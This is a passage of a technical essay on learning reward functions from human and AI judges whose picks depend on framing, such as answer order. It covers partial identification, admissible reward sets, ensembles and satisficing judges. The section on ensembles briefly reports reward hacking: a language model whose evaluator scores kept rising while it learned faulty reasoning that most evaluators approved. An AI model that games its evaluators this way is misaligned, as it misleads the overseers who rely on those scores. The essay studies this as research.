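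Benkert and colleagues offer a related method that needs only response times, which labelling software can easily record. It assumes that people decide more slowly when they are closer to indifferent, and that the two frames influence an indifferent person equally strongly in opposite directions. In the vaccination data, it estimated that 33.8% preferred to stay unvaccinated, close to the 33.5% who chose this without a default. But judges may respond slowly just because the answers are long.

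The remaining option is to report the bounds. This requires only the four assumptions, and a labelling project would just have to randomize the order and store it with each pick. The range is as wide as the share of people who follow the frame, so it is most informative when the frame has little effect. Knowing the direction of the selection narrows it. The population figure lies between 40% and 53% if the consistent customers are at least as keen on sharing as the others, and between 53% and 65% if they are no keener. The analyst needs a reason to believe one or the other, such as a clear pattern across subgroups.

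### A bias that every frame shares

All of these methods rely on the consistency principle, and Goldin and Reck give an example in which it fails. People choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and one of the two is the default. Some people follow the default. The others think about the choice but give too much weight to the present. Suppose someone in the second group is choosing between $100 today and $110 next month. By their own long-term standard, money next month is worth 95% as much as money today, so the $110 is worth $104.50 and they should wait. But when they choose, they discount it by a further 10%, to about $94, and take the $100. They do this whichever option is the default, so their choices count as consistent, and the principle wrongly implies that they prefer the $100.

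The same thing could happen in the privacy example. Suppose both policies describe the benefits of targeted advertising in large type and the risks in small print, and a quarter of the customers who share under both policies would refuse if they understood the risks. Then only 30% of all customers choose consistently and prefer sharing, which is 40% of the consistent group. The formula still gives 53%, because the observed choices are the same. The analyst also reports bounds of 40–65%, when the true range is 30–55%.

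To detect the mistake, the company would have to vary the small print as well as the default. Studying more customers or adjusting better for their traits won't reveal it. In Goldin and Reck's example, the analyst would likewise have to observe choices made in advance, when neither payment is immediate. A judge who favours long answers in both orders poses the same problem for a labelling project. Even if an order-swapping design meets the other three assumptions, it shows only what judges would pick if order had no influence.

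### Whether inconsistent judges have a preference to find

On one view, people who follow the frame have no preference that an analyst could recover. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who holds this view can stop at the consistent choosers. The 53% is then the answer, because extending it to everyone else would attribute opinions to people who have none. The conflicting scores for a reply to "Hello" fit this description well.

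Goldin argues the opposite, that the company should choose the default that suits the 25% of customers who are inconsistent. The default decides the outcome for them, but it makes no difference to the 75% who are consistent, as long as overriding it is no burden to them. Suppose again that 20% of the inconsistent group would rather share. Opt-in then gives the wrong result to 5% of all customers, and opt-out to 20%. But the company will choose opt-out if it follows the majority of its consistent customers or picks the default that fewer people reject.

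People who follow a frame may also do so for different reasons. Some may find it a real nuisance to override a default, while others may be making a mistake. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that these reasons call for opposite policies. The planner should generally choose the default that the fewest people will reject if the nuisance is real, but get people to choose actively if they are making mistakes.

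Some evidence indicates that inconsistent people often have views worth recovering. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which people said they wanted their choices to follow a rule of rational decision-making, then made choices that broke it. Of these people, 47% changed their choice to fit the rule, and 13% gave up the rule. This suggests that many people see their inconsistent choices as mistakes, although breaking such a rule differs from responding to a frame. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain it.

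Goldin's argument needs one change for a system that gives everyone the same answer, because consistent people can't override that answer as they could a default they dislike. The answer therefore affects both consistent and inconsistent people, so developers need to know what the whole population prefers, not just the inconsistent part. If 45% of the population prefers A but 53% of consistent judges do, a model trained only on those judges will still learn to give A.

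If developers don't know whether judges who follow the order of the options have a preference, they can publish three numbers for each pair instead of one. In the example, 40% of judges consistently choose A, 35% consistently choose B, and 25% follow the order. Readers who think the last group has no preference can leave it out, and those who think it has one can conclude that between 40% and 65% of judges prefer A.

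## Representing the reward as a set

The range from 40% to 65% is an example of partial identification, in which data narrow an unknown quantity to a set of values rather than a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how economists work with such sets. They first work out what they can conclude from the data under weak assumptions, then add stronger assumptions and report how much each one shrinks the set. They accept a large set if a smaller one would depend on assumptions few people believe.

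A reward function can be partially identified too. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward. If a judge prefers *x* to *y*, the reward of *x* must be at least as high as the reward of *y*. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints, so new feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it. The paper doesn't discuss framing, but developers can apply its definition to agreed comparisons to get the admissible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the accepted evidence.

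A set of rewards can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, which a single reward can't. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) defines a multi-representation of a ranking as a set of utility functions such that *x* ranks at least as high as *y* exactly when every function in the set gives *x* at least as high a value. If one function gives *x* a higher value and another gives *y* a higher value, the two options are unranked.

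### An example with one unknown weight

Suppose each answer has a helpfulness score *h* and a caution score *c*, written as (*h*, *c*), and its reward is

$$r = w\,h + (1-w)\,c$$

where the weight *w* is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. A judge compares four pairs of answers under two frames.

Under both frames, the judge picks (1, 3) over (2, 0). The rewards of these answers are 3 − 2*w* and 2*w*, so *w* is at most 3/4. The judge also picks (3, 1) over (0, 2) under both frames. Their rewards are 1 + 2*w* and 2 − 2*w*, so *w* is at least 1/4. On the other two pairs, the pick depends on the frame:

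| Pair | The first answer is better if | Pick under frame 1 | Pick under frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 2) | *w* > 1/3 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | *w* > 1/2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

If the developers impose all these picks as constraints, no weight satisfies them. The picks under frame 1 require *w* to be between 1/2 and 3/4, and those under frame 2 require it to be between 1/4 and 1/3.

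Keeping only the agreed comparisons leaves weights from 1/4 to 3/4. This range includes weights between 1/3 and 1/2, which don't fit all of the judge's picks under either frame. For example, with a weight of 0.4, (3, 1) is better than (1, 2), as in frame 1, but (0, 2) is better than (2, 0), as in frame 2.

These ranges depend on the formula for the reward. If a reward function could give each answer any number, the admissible set would rank only the pairs that the agreed comparisons link, either directly or through a chain. A cycle of comparisons would force every answer in it to have the same reward. The formula makes it possible to learn about some answers from picks between others, so it needs as much justification as the picks do.

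### Why more data may not help

Sometimes the admissible set is wide because there is too little data. After the first agreed comparison in the example, *w* could be anything up to 3/4, and the second comparison ruled out everything below 1/4. More agreed comparisons could narrow the range further.

In other cases, several rewards would lead to exactly the same picks. This is harmless if the rewards differ only by a constant, because the same answer is still best. It is more serious if brevity also matters but the two answers in each pair are always equally brief. We then can't learn the weight on brevity from the judge's picks, even after a million comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general condition for rewards that are weighted sums. If a change to the weights doesn't affect the reward difference in any compared pair, we can't detect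 it from the comparisons.

The set can also be wide because the frames conflict. Asking the judge to compare (2, 0) with (0, 2) another thousand times under each frame would only show more clearly that the picks differ between frames. Collecting more of the same data therefore helps when the dataset is small, but not when frames conflict or when different rewards lead to the same picks.

### Three ways to build the set

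Developers who want a set of rewards could train one reward model on the picks from each frame instead of using the agreed comparisons. They could also add every weighted average of those models to the set, which gives the models' convex hull. Suppose the two models in the example have weights of 0.6 and 0.3.

| Construction | Weights in the set | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints from agreed comparisons | 1/4 to 3/4 | The agreed comparisons are right, and the others show nothing |
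| One reward per frame | 0.3 and 0.6 | The picks under one of the frames reflect the right reward, and training finds it |
| Convex hull of those rewards | 0.3 to 0.6 | The right reward is one of the two or a compromise between them |

Whether 0.4 belongs in the set depends on how the frames affect the judge. If one frame brings out the judge's real values and the other distorts them, 0.4 can't be right. The agreed comparisons then give what Molinari calls an "outer region", a set that includes every value consistent with the data and assumptions but may also include others. This set is wider than necessary but still contains the true weight. If the frames instead push the judge in opposite directions from a weight of 0.4, both trained models are wrong, and only the sets that include compromises contain the true weight.

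One option dominates another if it is better under every reward in the set. Taking the convex hull never changes which options dominate others because, as in the anchoring example, an option that is better at both extremes is also better in between. But the hull can change which options are best under at least one reward. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but usually takes cheaper ones. One learned reward gives an hour nine times as much weight as a dollar, and the other does the opposite. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. The $9 flight is best under the first reward and the $1 flight under the second. The two middle flights are best only under intermediate weights, so an assistant that considers only the best flight under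 each learned reward would never suggest them.

Even the hull may be too small if errors can affect each feature separately, a case that Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider. In one test, the first reward gives cake a value of 3 and toast 0, the second reverses these values, and both give pasta a value of 1. If both 3s are mistakes and the 0s are correct, pasta is best, but pasta isn't best under any average of the two rewards. The agent has a limited supply of flour and can turn dough into cake or toast but not pasta, so it has to save flour to be able to make pasta. It did so when the set allowed for separate errors, but not when the set didn't.

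In the example with one weight, the agreed comparisons give exactly the convex hull of the two frames' full ranges, but with more weights they can give a larger set. Suppose an answer's reward is its helpfulness plus *x* times its caution plus *y* times its brevity, and the agreed comparisons show only that *x* and *y* are each between 0 and 2. The picks under frame 1 put both weights above 1, and those under frame 2 put both below 1. Compared with answer Q, answer P has 1.5 points more helpfulness, one point less caution and one point more brevity, so its lead is 1.5 − *x* + *y*. Within either frame's range, *x* exceeds *y* by at most 1, so P leads by at least 0.5. But the agreed comparisons also allow *x* = 2 and *y* = 0, which puts P behind by 0.5, so they leave P and Q unranked even though P is better under both frames.

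The developers can fix this by asking the judge to compare P and Q, because the picks will agree and rule out that combination of weights. If the judge follows a reward of this form under each frame and compares every possible pair, a standard result about convex sets implies that only the hull will remain. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves a related result, that the set of utility functions behind an incomplete ranking of gambles is essentially unique.

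### Allowing for mistakes

A hard constraint excludes every reward that conflicts with it, so a single mistaken constraint can exclude the correct reward. If developers collect 1,000 agreed comparisons and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is about 0.004%.

A confidence set allows for this. Its construction guarantees that it will contain the right reward in, say, 95% of datasets. To build one, developers could have judges compare each pair of answers 100 times under each of two frames, and impose a constraint only if the same answer wins at least 66 times under both. If neither answer is truly more likely to win under both frames, the chance of imposing a constraint anyway is below 0.2%, by the binomial formula. With 25 pairs, the chance of even one wrong constraint is below 5%. If a true constraint fails the test, the set is wider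 than necessary but still contains the right reward.

The test uses the win rates under each frame because one matching pair of picks is weak evidence, as the close pair in the earlier table showed.

Molinari describes a more general method that gives each possible value a penalty for violating the constraints, then keeps every value whose penalty is within a small tolerance of the lowest. The tolerance should shrink as data accumulate, but if it shrinks too fast, the method can miss part of the set.

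This method suits random errors, but it can hide a conflict between frames. Suppose the developers impose all the picks in the weight example and use the squared shortfall in reward as the penalty. The total penalty is lowest at *w* = 0.44, which does not fit the picks under either frame. Because this method always returns an answer, the developers would not see the empty set that would have shown their assumptions were wrong. Developers should therefore check for conflicts between frames before they allow for noise.

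### What unlimited data could reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward. It considers agents that act over many steps and a judge who compares trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Two rewards are indistinguishable for a given kind of data if they would produce exactly the same data.

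| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible parts of trajectories | The reward for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | The reward for steps the agent can't reach, and how reward is divided between earlier and later steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | All of that, the scale of the reward, and possibly more |
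| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, plus the scale |

To move reward between steps without changing any comparison of complete trajectories, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for going from state *s* to state *s*′. Here γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value, and Φ is any function that has the same value in every starting state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one at the start that is the same for every trajectory.

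Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how large the reward difference is. If the judge in the weight example picks (2, 0) over (0, 2) 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the reward difference, 4*w* − 2, so *w* is about 0.75. A judge who never makes mistakes would show only that *w* is above 1/2. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

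Turning agreed comparisons into hard constraints discards information about how strong each preference is. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the picks don't show whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where developers collected them. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because actions may have uncertain outcomes, and choosing between such actions can depend on how strong the preferences are.

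But ignoring the strength of a preference can also prevent errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a pick as

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward, β measures how much attention the judge pays to it, and η covers defaults, order and similar influences. A judge may split evenly between two answers because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot.

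Xing gives an example in which answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges usually pick the better answer in every pair. The judges pay much more attention to the difference between B and C, so the log-odds of picking the better answer are 2 for that pair but only 0.4 for the other two. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training then gives B the highest reward. Developers would get the right order if they instead turned each majority into a constraint.

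Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. For any set of rewards, some combination of defaults would explain the observed pick rates perfectly. A larger model or more comparisons can't solve this problem, but other measurements might. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response times revealed far more about the size of the difference than the picks did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that estimates an average and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone can't identify both, but they can when combined with judgments of whether each answer passes two fixed standards.

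Developers can also learn about rewards from people's behaviour, though rewards learned in one environment may not transfer to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's likely results change, a reward inferred from demonstrations may imply any value for that action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests experiments that show how people's behaviour changes between environments. The demonstrations can be imperfect. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set for a demonstrator whose behaviour falls short of the best by an amount within known limits, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators.

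A set of possible rewards can remain wide even with several kinds of feedback. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulation, six pieces of feedback about an agent's tastes left the difference in value between two ways of driving anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback wasn't enough to determine which way was better.

### Sets and probability distributions

A Bayesian would object that a set doesn't record how plausible each reward is. In the example, a weight of 0.26 counts as much as 0.5, even if experience with similar judges makes 0.5 far more likely. Bayesians instead start with a prior probability distribution over rewards and update it on the data, which lets them calculate the expected reward of any answer. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses this approach, treating the reward a designer wrote down as evidence and inferring a distribution over the rewards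 the designer may have intended.

The usual reply is that data can't update every part of the prior. Used as constraints, the two agreed comparisons rule out weights below 1/4 or above 3/4, but all weights from 1/4 to 3/4 fit them equally well. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that in such cases the conclusions depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

Choosing a neutral prior is also hard. One developer might treat all values of *w* from 1/4 to 3/4 as equally likely. Another might ask how many points of caution one point of helpfulness is worth, and treat all values from 1/3 to 3 as equally likely. A third might ask how many points of helpfulness one point of caution is worth, and also treat all values in the same range as equally likely. Their probabilities that (2, 0) is better than (0, 2) would be 50%, 75% and 25%, respectively, even though they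 have the same evidence and all tried to be neutral.

A distribution can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. With the first developer's prior, the central 95% interval runs from 0.2625 to 0.7375, which excludes 0.26 even though that value fits the data perfectly. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) cites a general result by Moon and Schorfheide that Bayesian intervals are too small in such problems by the usual statistical standard. The influence of the prior varies between applications. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) found that the prior hardly affected estimates of the effects of oil supply shocks, because the data had already narrowed the range.

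If the frames conflict, ordinary updating can produce a confident answer that fits neither frame. Suppose developers repeat each of the four comparisons in the example 400 times under each frame, always with the same result, and fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the picks. The estimate of *w* is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.49. More repeats would only narrow the interval. Showing frame 1 three times as often as frame 2 would move the estimate to 0.61. Krasheninnikov and colleagues criticise this way of combining conflicting sources, because at least one of the models behind the sources must be wrong. A Bayesian could model how each frame distorts the picks, but the result would depend on that model.

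Molinari describes a compromise between the two approaches, proposed by Kitagawa and Giacomini, that uses a single prior for whatever the data can revise and a set of priors for the rest. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, illustrates a drawback with the example of a new policy. A cautious planner judges the policy by its worst expected result under any prior in the set. Before the planner sees any data, that result is zero. After the data arrive, it is negative on average, and the more informative the data are, the worse it gets. The mismatch arises because the planner assumes that the policy's effect is zero on average, which ties beliefs about one range that the data might leave open to beliefs about another. Lim proves that the mismatch disappears if and only if the set of priors lets beliefs about each such range vary independently of beliefs about the others. Allowing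 every distribution over each range meets this condition.

Evidence about which weights are plausible is worth using, and developers can do so by narrowing the set or giving some weights more probability. Without such evidence, a set has the advantage of showing which conclusions follow from the comparisons and which depend on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli judge each choice by its worst case because they know that the reward is in the set, but not how likely each possibility is.

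### Sets and ensembles

Developers often measure uncertainty about the reward by training several reward models separately, for example from different random starting points, and checking where they disagree. This group of models is called an ensemble. It contains only a few of the rewards in an admissible set, which includes every reward that fits the data.

In the weight example, if an ensemble were trained on the pooled picks from both frames, every member would have a weight near 0.47, given enough data. The developers would see almost no disagreement among them, although the judge's picks conflict on two of the four pairs. Training some members on frame 1 and others on frame 2 would reveal the conflict, because it is the same as building a set with one reward per frame.

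An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, using much the same argument that Xu and colleagues used about length. The scores would be identical if the favoured answers really were better, so developers need outside evidence, such as a reliable check of the answers.

Shared errors also limit how much developers gain by adding models. By a standard formula that Afrin and Shihab use, the average of ten equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is only as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent models. Adding more such models can never raise that number above 2.

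Averaging can still help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on a reward close enough to the true one will also score well on the true one, and uses this result to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments that support this, in which ensembles did better when their models already differed before reward training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the limits of the approach with an experiment in which a language model learned to solve mathematics problems from the combined scores of several AI evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first but later fell while its scores kept rising, because it had learned faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved.

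An admissible set can have the same weakness if the judge has the same bias in every frame, such as a preference for padding, because the comparisons on which the frames agree may then exclude the right reward.

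## Whether more framings can settle the ranking

When frames conflict, repeating the same comparisons doesn't narrow the admissible set. Developers could instead try new frames, such as a third wording or another screen layout. Under P* this never helps, because a new frame can only remove comparisons. But it can help an observer who knows how each frame distorts choices and can therefore infer which preferences might have produced them.

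Benkert and Netzer (2015) work out when more framings can settle the ranking. Their working paper, *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, preceded their 2018 journal article of the same name. They assume that a person has a true preference ≻, which ranks all the options by how good they are for that person. A distortion function *d* combines this preference with a frame *f* to give *d*(≻, *f*), the ranking that the person's choices follow under that frame. The observer knows *d*, sees the frame and the choices, and keeps every true preference that fits. These preferences form a feasible set, made up of rankings instead of rewards.

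Benkert and Netzer ask which frame a government should use to help people choose well. They call a frame optimal if the person's choices under it are at least as good as under any other frame, whichever of the remaining preferences is the true one. People who run a labelling project similarly want to find the best way to present answers to judges, though Benkert and Netzer don't discuss AI training.

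### Two people who stop looking early

Suppose the true ranking is *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, from best to worst. In Benkert and Netzer's first example, the person is a satisficer, who follows Herbert Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option on a list. The top two options, *c* and *a*, are acceptable. If neither is available, the person looks again and takes the better of *b* and *d*. When the list is alphabetical, they take *a* even if *c* is available, so their choices follow the ranking *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*.

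An observer who knows this procedure can narrow the true ranking down to *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* or *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, but no further. Under either ranking, the person takes whichever of *a* and *c* is listed first, so no reordering can show which is better.

The second example is a limited searcher. A search engine shows two options on its first page and two on its second. The person takes the best available option on the first page, and turns to the second only if nothing on the first is available. With *a* and *b* on the first page, the choices follow the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. They reveal that the person prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, because each pair shared a page, but choosing *a* over *c* reveals nothing because those options were on different pages. Six of the 24 possible rankings fit these two preferences.

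Now the observer puts *a* and *d* on the first page. The choices follow *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*, so *a* is better than *d*, and *c* is better than *b*. Four rankings fit both sets of choices:

- *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*
- *a*, *c*, *d*, *b*
- *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*
- *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*

In all four, *a* and *c* are the top two. The best first page therefore contains *a* and *c*, although the observer still doesn't know which is better. Showing that page would leave only the true ranking, because the person would choose *c* over *a* and *b* over *d*.

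### When no frame can help

Benkert and Netzer describe a whole class of people whose choices can't show how to present options to them. A distortion function has the frame-cancellation property if, for every preference and every two frames,

$$d(d(\succ, f_1), f_2) = d(\succ, f_2)$$

Under this property, applying one frame and then another gives the same ranking as applying only the second. Alphabetical order turns the satisficer's ranking *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* into *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Reverse alphabetical order turns both of these into *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, so the property holds. It fails for the limited searcher. A first page of *a* and *b* turns *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* into *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. A first page of *a* and *d* then turns that into *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*, but it turns the original ranking into *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*.

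If the property holds, no amount of choice data can show that any frame is worse than another, because the ranking a person's choices follow under any given frame could be their true preference. If it is, that frame does no harm, and any frame that changes their choices makes them worse off. The property also holds for someone who always takes the default of two options, and for anyone who can sort options into grades but can't tell options of the same grade apart and lets the frame decide between them.

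Benkert and Netzer also prove that choices under all the frames reveal an optimal frame if and only if they reveal the true preference. This assumes that every preference has at least one frame that doesn't distort it. Suppose two different preferences lead to the same choices under every frame. Because each preference has a frame that doesn't distort it, a frame that is optimal for both would have to distort neither. But the two preferences would then lead to different choices under that frame, a contradiction. Developers therefore can't expect to find the best screen layout from judges' picks if those picks could never reveal what the judges prefer. As the search example shows, however, they may find the best layout before they know the whole preference.

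If the choices can reveal the preference, the number of frames needed depends on how the person chooses. For the limited searcher, two frames are enough to find the best first page, or three if the first page holds exactly half the options and that half is an odd number, such as three out of six. For any way of choosing from *m* options, the working paper proves an upper limit of

$$m! - 1$$

frames. There are *m*! possible rankings, and the observer can always pick the next frame so that it rules out at least one. The limit is 23 frames for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. Benkert and Netzer show that some distortion functions reach it, but they built their example for that purpose, and each of its frames does no more than confirm or exclude a single ranking. On the other hand, the limit counts frames rather than picks. Each observation is a complete ranking under one frame, and ranking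 ten options can take 45 pairwise comparisons.

### Judges who settle for good enough

Suppose a satisficing judge reads two answers in order and picks the first acceptable one, or the better one if neither is acceptable. If only one answer is acceptable, it wins in both orders, and if neither is, the better one does. But if both are acceptable, the judge picks whichever comes first, so an agreement filter discards the pair, no matter how many times the judge sees it. These consequences follow from the definitions and are not published results.

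The filter discards more pairs as the language model improves. If half of the model's answers are acceptable, and the two answers in a pair are independent, both are acceptable in 25% of pairs, and the filter discards those. If 90% are acceptable, it discards 81% of pairs, and about 95% of the remaining pairs contain one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. The reward model then learns what makes an answer acceptable but hardly anything about what makes it excellent. In experiments by He and colleagues, pairs of good answers were also the most useful for DPO.

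Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve the problem of satisficers, judges who pick the first acceptable answer they read. When both answers are acceptable, the log-odds of picking a given answer are equal and opposite in the two orders, so the model fits the same reward to both answers even if one is much better. Developers can at least check for satisficers by swapping the order of the answers. A judge who gives the first answer a constant bonus should change their pick on close pairs of any quality, while a satisficer should do so only when both answers are acceptable, and should be consistent on two bad answers that are nearly equal. The AI judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested don't fit the satisficing pattern, because they leaned towards the second answer.

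A judge who is a limited searcher needs a different remedy. If the project shows eight answers on two screens and the judge rarely opens the second, developers can move answers between screens until the important ones have appeared on the same screen. This works only if a screen can show several answers at once. With just two answers on separate screens, the judge picks whichever is on the first, so developers don't learn which one the judge prefers.

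### Changing the standard instead of the order

Changing something other than the order can reveal a satisficer's preference. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) gives an example in which the order stays alphabetical but the person's standard for "good enough" differs from day to day. On Mondays the person chooses *c* whenever it is available and otherwise *a*; on Fridays, *a* whenever it is available and otherwise *c*. P* therefore leaves *a* and *c* unranked.

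If the person is a satisficer who can go back to earlier options, Monday's choices settle the ranking. The person passed over *a*, which came first, for *c*, so *a* was below that day's standard. They would do this only if *c* were better than *a*. They also chose *a* over *b*, so *b* must have been below the standard too, and *a* must be better than *b*. The true ranking is therefore *c*, *a*, *b*, and the observer can infer it without knowing the standard on either day. Rubinstein and Salant prove that if the data fit this kind of satisficing, they determine the whole ranking exactly when, in at least one of the observed rankings, the top two options appear in the opposite order to the list.

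A labelling project could use this by asking judges to apply a higher standard. Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 8 out of 10, and a judge accepts anything above 6. The judge will pick whichever comes first. With a standard of 7.5 or 9, the judge will pick the better answer in both orders. But the instruction must raise the standard without changing what the judge values. If "be stricter" makes the judge care more about accuracy and less about tone, the judge will be comparing the answers by different criteria.

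A judge's standards may also vary on their own, and then repetition can help. Suppose a judge sees a pair six times, three times with A first and three times with B first. They pick A every time it comes first and once when it comes second. A filter that requires every pick to agree discards the pair. But if the judge is a satisficer who never makes mistakes, picking A once when it came second proves that A is better. Real judges do make mistakes, so developers would want several such picks before relying on them.

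### Whether the observer has to know the distortion

All these inferences depend on the distortion function, and choices alone may not reveal it. Benkert and Netzer illustrate this with two options and two frames. On one theory, the first frame leaves preferences undistorted and the second reverses them. On the other theory, the frames swap roles. One observed choice would identify the preference if we knew which theory was true, but if both are possible, no choice data can show which is right. For example, a patient might choose surgery after reading survival figures and radiation after reading mortality figures. One theory implies that the patient prefers surgery, the other radiation, and both fit the choices.

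Rubinstein and Salant reply that reading a preference directly from choices also assumes a distortion function, one that changes nothing. Two conflicting rankings from the same person refute that assumption. Other theories can be refuted too. One might be that the person in the Monday example takes the last option on the list when nothing is good enough. Choosing *c* from all three options would then mean that neither *a* nor *b* was good enough, so the person should take *b* when offered only *a* and *b*. They take *a* instead, which refutes the theory.

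With the right theory, a few choices can reveal a lot. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a voter ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. P* would rank only Centre above Right. But suppose the voter's errors are small enough to swap only neighbouring parties. Then a party ranked two places above another must truly be above it. Left is therefore above Right, from the first ranking, and Centre is above Left, from the second, so the true ranking is Centre, Left, Right.

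A theory of how people make mistakes can also overturn a comparison that holds across framings. Rubinstein and Salant consider someone who ranks four options *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* and later *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*, placing *b* above *a* both times. Suppose that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they also reverse the order of everything between them. Then their true ranking must be either *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* or *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and both place *a* above *b*. The example shows that treating agreement as evidence of a preference requires an assumption about mistakes. It doesn't suggest that agreed comparisons are often wrong, since few people are likely to make mistakes in this way.

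The reply therefore shows that every method needs an assumption, but not that all assumptions are equally risky. Developers who wrongly treat a judge as a limited searcher may get a complete but wrong ranking, whereas using P* when the frames conflict leaves some options unranked. A sensible compromise, which Rubinstein and Salant also describe, is to consider several theories, drop those that the data refute, and keep every preference that fits any of the rest. Benkert and Netzer show that adding the theory that the person makes no mistakes never stops this method from finding a preference it would otherwise find. Adding other theories can considerably widen the set of preferences kept, as the two theories about the patient do.

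Evidence other than choices can rule out some theories. Benkert and Netzer mention eye-tracking and records of how people browse. A labelling project could record whether a judge scrolled to the end of the second answer before picking the first. Response times are another source. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the vaccination data, their response-time estimate was the closest to the no-default figure 57% of the time, compared with 23% for the share among consistent choosers and 21% for a simple average of the two defaults. But this method estimates the preferences of a population, so it wouldn't show which of two answers a particular judge prefers.

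Some frames mainly affect how well people understand their options, and Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, show that observers can sometimes rank such frames without assuming anything about tastes. In their example, employees choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one, which sometimes gives better access to doctors:

| Description of the plans | Choose the cheap plan when access is equal | Choose the cheap plan when the expensive one has better access |
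|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

Randomly switching about 3% of the cheap choices and 63% of the expensive ones in the first row would reproduce the second. The plain-language choices are therefore just a noisier version of the standard ones, and the standard description serves people better whatever they value. The method assumes that people choose sensibly given what they know. Developers could try something similar by inserting an error into some answers and checking which frame makes the judges' picks respond to it most. The result could, for instance, justify dropping picks made under a tight deadline.

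People who follow a frame may have no preference to recover, and this doubt applies here too. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists for imagining a rational agent inside each person, a model it calls psychologically and philosophically problematic. If the objection is right, asking a satisficing judge to apply a higher standard may make the judge form a preference rather than reveal one.

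## Choosing an action when several rewards remain possible

Even after developers have tried new frames and theories of how a judge makes mistakes, several rewards may fit the evidence, and the system still has to act. Suppose a writing assistant can give a user's draft a heavy rewrite (A), a light edit (B) or a careless trim (C), or leave it alone, which is the status quo (S). Judges compared the results under two equivalent wordings of a question, and training produced one reward function for each:

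| Option | Reward, frame 1 | Reward, frame 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavy rewrite | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B: light edit | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| S: leave it alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C: careless trim | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |

B dominates S because it has a higher reward under both frames, and every other option dominates C. A is better than B and S under frame 1 but worse than both under frame 2, so dominance does not rank A against either of them. A and B are therefore undominated, but no option is dominant. Only B improves on the status quo under both frames.

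Other rules can choose between A and B. Here *r*(*a*) is the reward of option *a*, and *r* ranges over the admissible reward set *R*.

$$\text{Maximin:}\quad \max_a \min_{r \in R} r(a)$$

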